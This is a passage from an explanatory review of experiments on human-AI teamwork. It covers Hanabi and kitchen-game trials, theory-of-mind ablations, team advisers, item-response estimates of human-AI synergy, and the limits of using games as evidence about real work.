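Other measures come from questionnaires. On the NASA Task Load Index, people rate how demanding, tiring and frustrating a task was. To measure trust, researchers ask whether people expect the AI to help when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt them. Researchers also ask whether people understand the AI's intentions and whether they feel that it understands theirs, though this last answer is only an impression.

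*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team, developed with data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned one. Including a human partner lets researchers see whether low ratings are specific to AI partners or whether people would rate any stranger much the same.

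### Similar scores and different preferences in Hanabi

Siu and colleagues also ran their own Hanabi trial with 29 adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced players. Each person played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based program, without being told which was which. One aim was to test whether people would prefer the learned partner, Other-Play, and the researchers expected they would. Other-Play's training is meant to prevent the private conventions that agents develop when they practise with copies of themselves.

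The scores did not differ significantly between the two programs (p = 0.709). At the end, participants compared the programs on eight questions. They significantly favoured SmartBot on seven, including which one they preferred, trusted, understood better and felt better understood by. They were split on the eighth, mental workload.

Some people preferred the partner with which they scored lower. Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were:

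| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

Participants' comments suggest that Other-Play was hard to interpret. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues note that some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a human partner could discover only by watching for a long time. The comments also showed that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to coordinate with it, so a low workload can be a bad sign.

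Participants' ratings after each game were only loosely related to the score. Their ratings of how well the team played correlated with the score at about 0.28, while their ratings of their own play and the program's play had no significant correlation with it. Only asking people how good their AI partner was would therefore have revealed little about the points it helped them earn.

The lack of a difference in score is weaker evidence than the preferences. Scores varied widely between people, and one participant's three-game totals differed by 57 points, so a trial with 29 people could easily have missed a modest advantage for either program. Scores also rose between the first and second sets of games, probably because people were learning. The preferences were consistent enough to be clear even in this small group.

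The programs differed in almost every way, so the trial can't show that SmartBot's popularity came from how it models its partner. People may instead have preferred SmartBot because they found it easier to form a mental model of it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people, found that the team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, including how varied the AI's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents.

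### Switching theory of mind on and off

Researchers can find out what a partner model contributes by removing it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) did this with a language-model agent that worked in a shared kitchen at the same time as a person. "Mutual" means that each partner models the other. The agent had one component that inferred what its partner was doing and adjusted its strategy, and another that exchanged messages.

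The study had 68 valid participants, and each worked with the agent both with and without its theory-of-mind component. Participants were also divided into four groups by who could send messages: both the person and the agent, only the agent, only the person, or neither. The researchers measured each team's score and asked participants how well they understood the agent and how well it seemed to understand them.

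The theory-of-mind component didn't significantly change the score, but people reported understanding the agent better and feeling better understood when the component was on. The finding that people felt better understood is less certain for the group in which only the person could send messages, because the paper's text contradicts a table in its appendix on this point.

Teams scored lower when the human and the agent could message each other. Most participants thought messaging the agent added to their burden, which makes sense in a game where the food keeps cooking while someone types. A spoken exchange, or a task with natural pauses, might have given a different result.

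When a rule-based program replaced the person, the agent averaged 136 points with theory of mind and 115.5 without it, over ten games each. Testing only with simulated partners would therefore have suggested a gain of about 20 points. People may have made up for the simpler agent's weaknesses by adapting to it, or the gain may have been specific to that program. With only ten games per version, chance could also explain part of the gap.

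Whether the human trial rules out a gain of that size depends on how much each person's score changed from one version to the other. In a simple comparison of the two versions, the smallest average gain that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × s / √n

where n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of their individual differences in score. With 68 people and an s of 40 points, for example, this is about 14 points, so the study would very probably have detected a 20-point gain. If s were 80, the figure would be about 27 points, and the study could easily have missed it.

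Comparisons within the messaging groups have even less statistical power. If the groups were equal in size, each had 17 people, and with an s of 40 the smallest gain the study could reliably detect within one group would again be about 27 points. Theory of mind might have helped the pairs who couldn't talk and made no difference to the others, without producing a significant result overall. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that this component produces a large gain for everyone, but it can't show that the component has no effect.

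Yu and colleagues did find a higher score with their belief model, but they had many more participants, and in their game a clear first move could settle which goal both players chose. In a kitchen game, players usually lose a few seconds to a misunderstanding and can recover from it. Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues also found score differences with human partners, but they compared whole training methods, so their results are weaker evidence about the partner model itself.

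The improvement in how people felt may still matter. Someone who feels understood may be more willing to keep working with an AI or to leave tasks to it, which might not affect the score in a short game. Feeling understood could also do harm if it led people to rely on an agent that was no better at the task.

### Advisers that watch a team

An AI can also model people in order to advise them. In the ASIST programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, artificial advisers inferred the beliefs of search-and-rescue teams in Minecraft. An adviser can infer a belief correctly and still fail to help. For example, it may correctly infer that a rescuer wrongly believes a room is empty, but its warning is useless if the rescuer is already too far away to return in time. A trial therefore has to measure the accuracy of the inferences separately from the effect of the advice.

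In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2023) studied 145 people in 29 teams of five, who solved a problem together over chat. A network of Bayesian agents estimated each member's beliefs from the messages. The researchers found that people struggled to use everything their teammates told them, especially when there were many messages, and gave too little weight to information that was useful but ambiguous.

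They also used the model to measure each person's theory of mind, and this measure predicted how well individuals and teams performed. When calculated from the first quarter of a team's messages, it explained about 8% of the variation in final performance, which was a large improvement on earlier methods but is a weak basis for deciding which teams need help.

Westby and Riedl report that their agent could generate interventions that would improve a team's performance. But they recorded only all-human teams, so the data can't show how people would respond to the agent's messages. Seo and colleagues tested their coach with people, and it raised scores, though perhaps partly because it could see the whole map.

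### The person's theory of mind

People also differ in how well they model an AI, which could affect a team as much as the AI's model of them. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. They define theory of mind here as the ability to infer what the AI does and doesn't know and to adapt what one tells it.

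Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone (θ) and with an AI (κ). On a question with a difficulty of 1, someone with θ = 0 and κ = 1 would have a 27% chance of solving it alone and a 50% chance with the AI. Estimating the two abilities separately lets researchers test whether the people who are best at solving problems alone are also best at working with an AI.

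The people who do best alone are not entirely the same people who do best with an AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses Riedl and Weidmann's study, reports that a statistical model with two abilities predicted the answers better than a model with one, by about five standard errors. People with better theory of mind did better with the AI, but not when they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking affected the quality of the AI's replies.

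The people who benefited most on questions the AI could solve also tended to benefit most on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). Good collaborators may have known when to copy the AI's answer, but that alone would not explain this pattern.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* goes too far when it concludes that access to AI gives no benefit to a person whose theory of mind is zero. The estimate is −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. If these numbers are on the scale of the formula above, someone with a 50% chance of solving a problem alone could have anything from a 30% to a 67% chance with the AI.

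The link between theory of mind and success is also a correlation. General intelligence is an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped people working alone as well. But people who are good at perspective-taking may also write clearer requests. Researchers could test whether the link is causal by teaching half the participants to think about what the AI knows and comparing their results with the rest.

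On average, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but they compare the team with a person working alone. A stricter test is whether the team beats the better of its two members. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better member alone but beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

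The stricter test doesn't apply to every task. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so there is no solo score to beat. By contrast, a person or a language model can answer Riedl and Weidmann's problems without help. Their study is good evidence that understanding an AI helps people get more from its answers, but much weaker evidence about tasks in which both partners have to act at the same moment.

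### How far games resemble work

Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments on teams of people and AI published between 2015 and 2025. Studies of teamwork that weren't tied to one industry made up the largest group. Games, aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare each accounted for a substantial share. Across the experiments, researchers most often measured performance, then trust. Since 2020, the field has moved from controlled demonstrations towards more practical, higher-stakes settings.

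The review by Kargarnovin and colleagues classifies studies by field, but a study in a practical field such as emergency response may still take place in a simulator with student volunteers. The reviewers didn't assess the quality of individual studies because the methods varied too much for one scoring system, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have studied than to how reliable the findings are. It recommends more studies in real settings and over longer periods.

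Games share some features with real work. Two cooks in a game who keep blocking each other have much the same problem as a warehouse worker and a robot in a narrow aisle. Researchers can also repeat a game hundreds of times without hurting anyone. A laboratory game is probably a reasonable test of whether an AI can predict someone's next move and stay out of the way.

Siu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment is a better test of short partnerships than of ones that last for months. Its sessions took about two hours, and participants couldn't discuss strategy with their partner. Regular Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and review it afterwards. Coworkers can do the same, which might make up for a weak partner model.

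Fatigue and responsibility are also hard to reproduce. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) note that people become less vigilant when they are tired or overloaded, and that badly designed alerts can make them complacent or lead them to ignore warnings. An adviser that interrupts four times in a short game may seem helpful, but the same rate could be unbearable over a hospital shift. People may also check the AI's work more often when a patient might be harmed, and a game score wouldn't include the time this takes.

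Results can also depend on who takes part. In the Hanabi trial, novices gave the two programs similar ratings, while experienced players rated Other-Play much lower. Siu and colleagues point out that experts are likely to be among the first users of such systems at work. A trial that recruits only beginners could therefore miss the objections of likely users.
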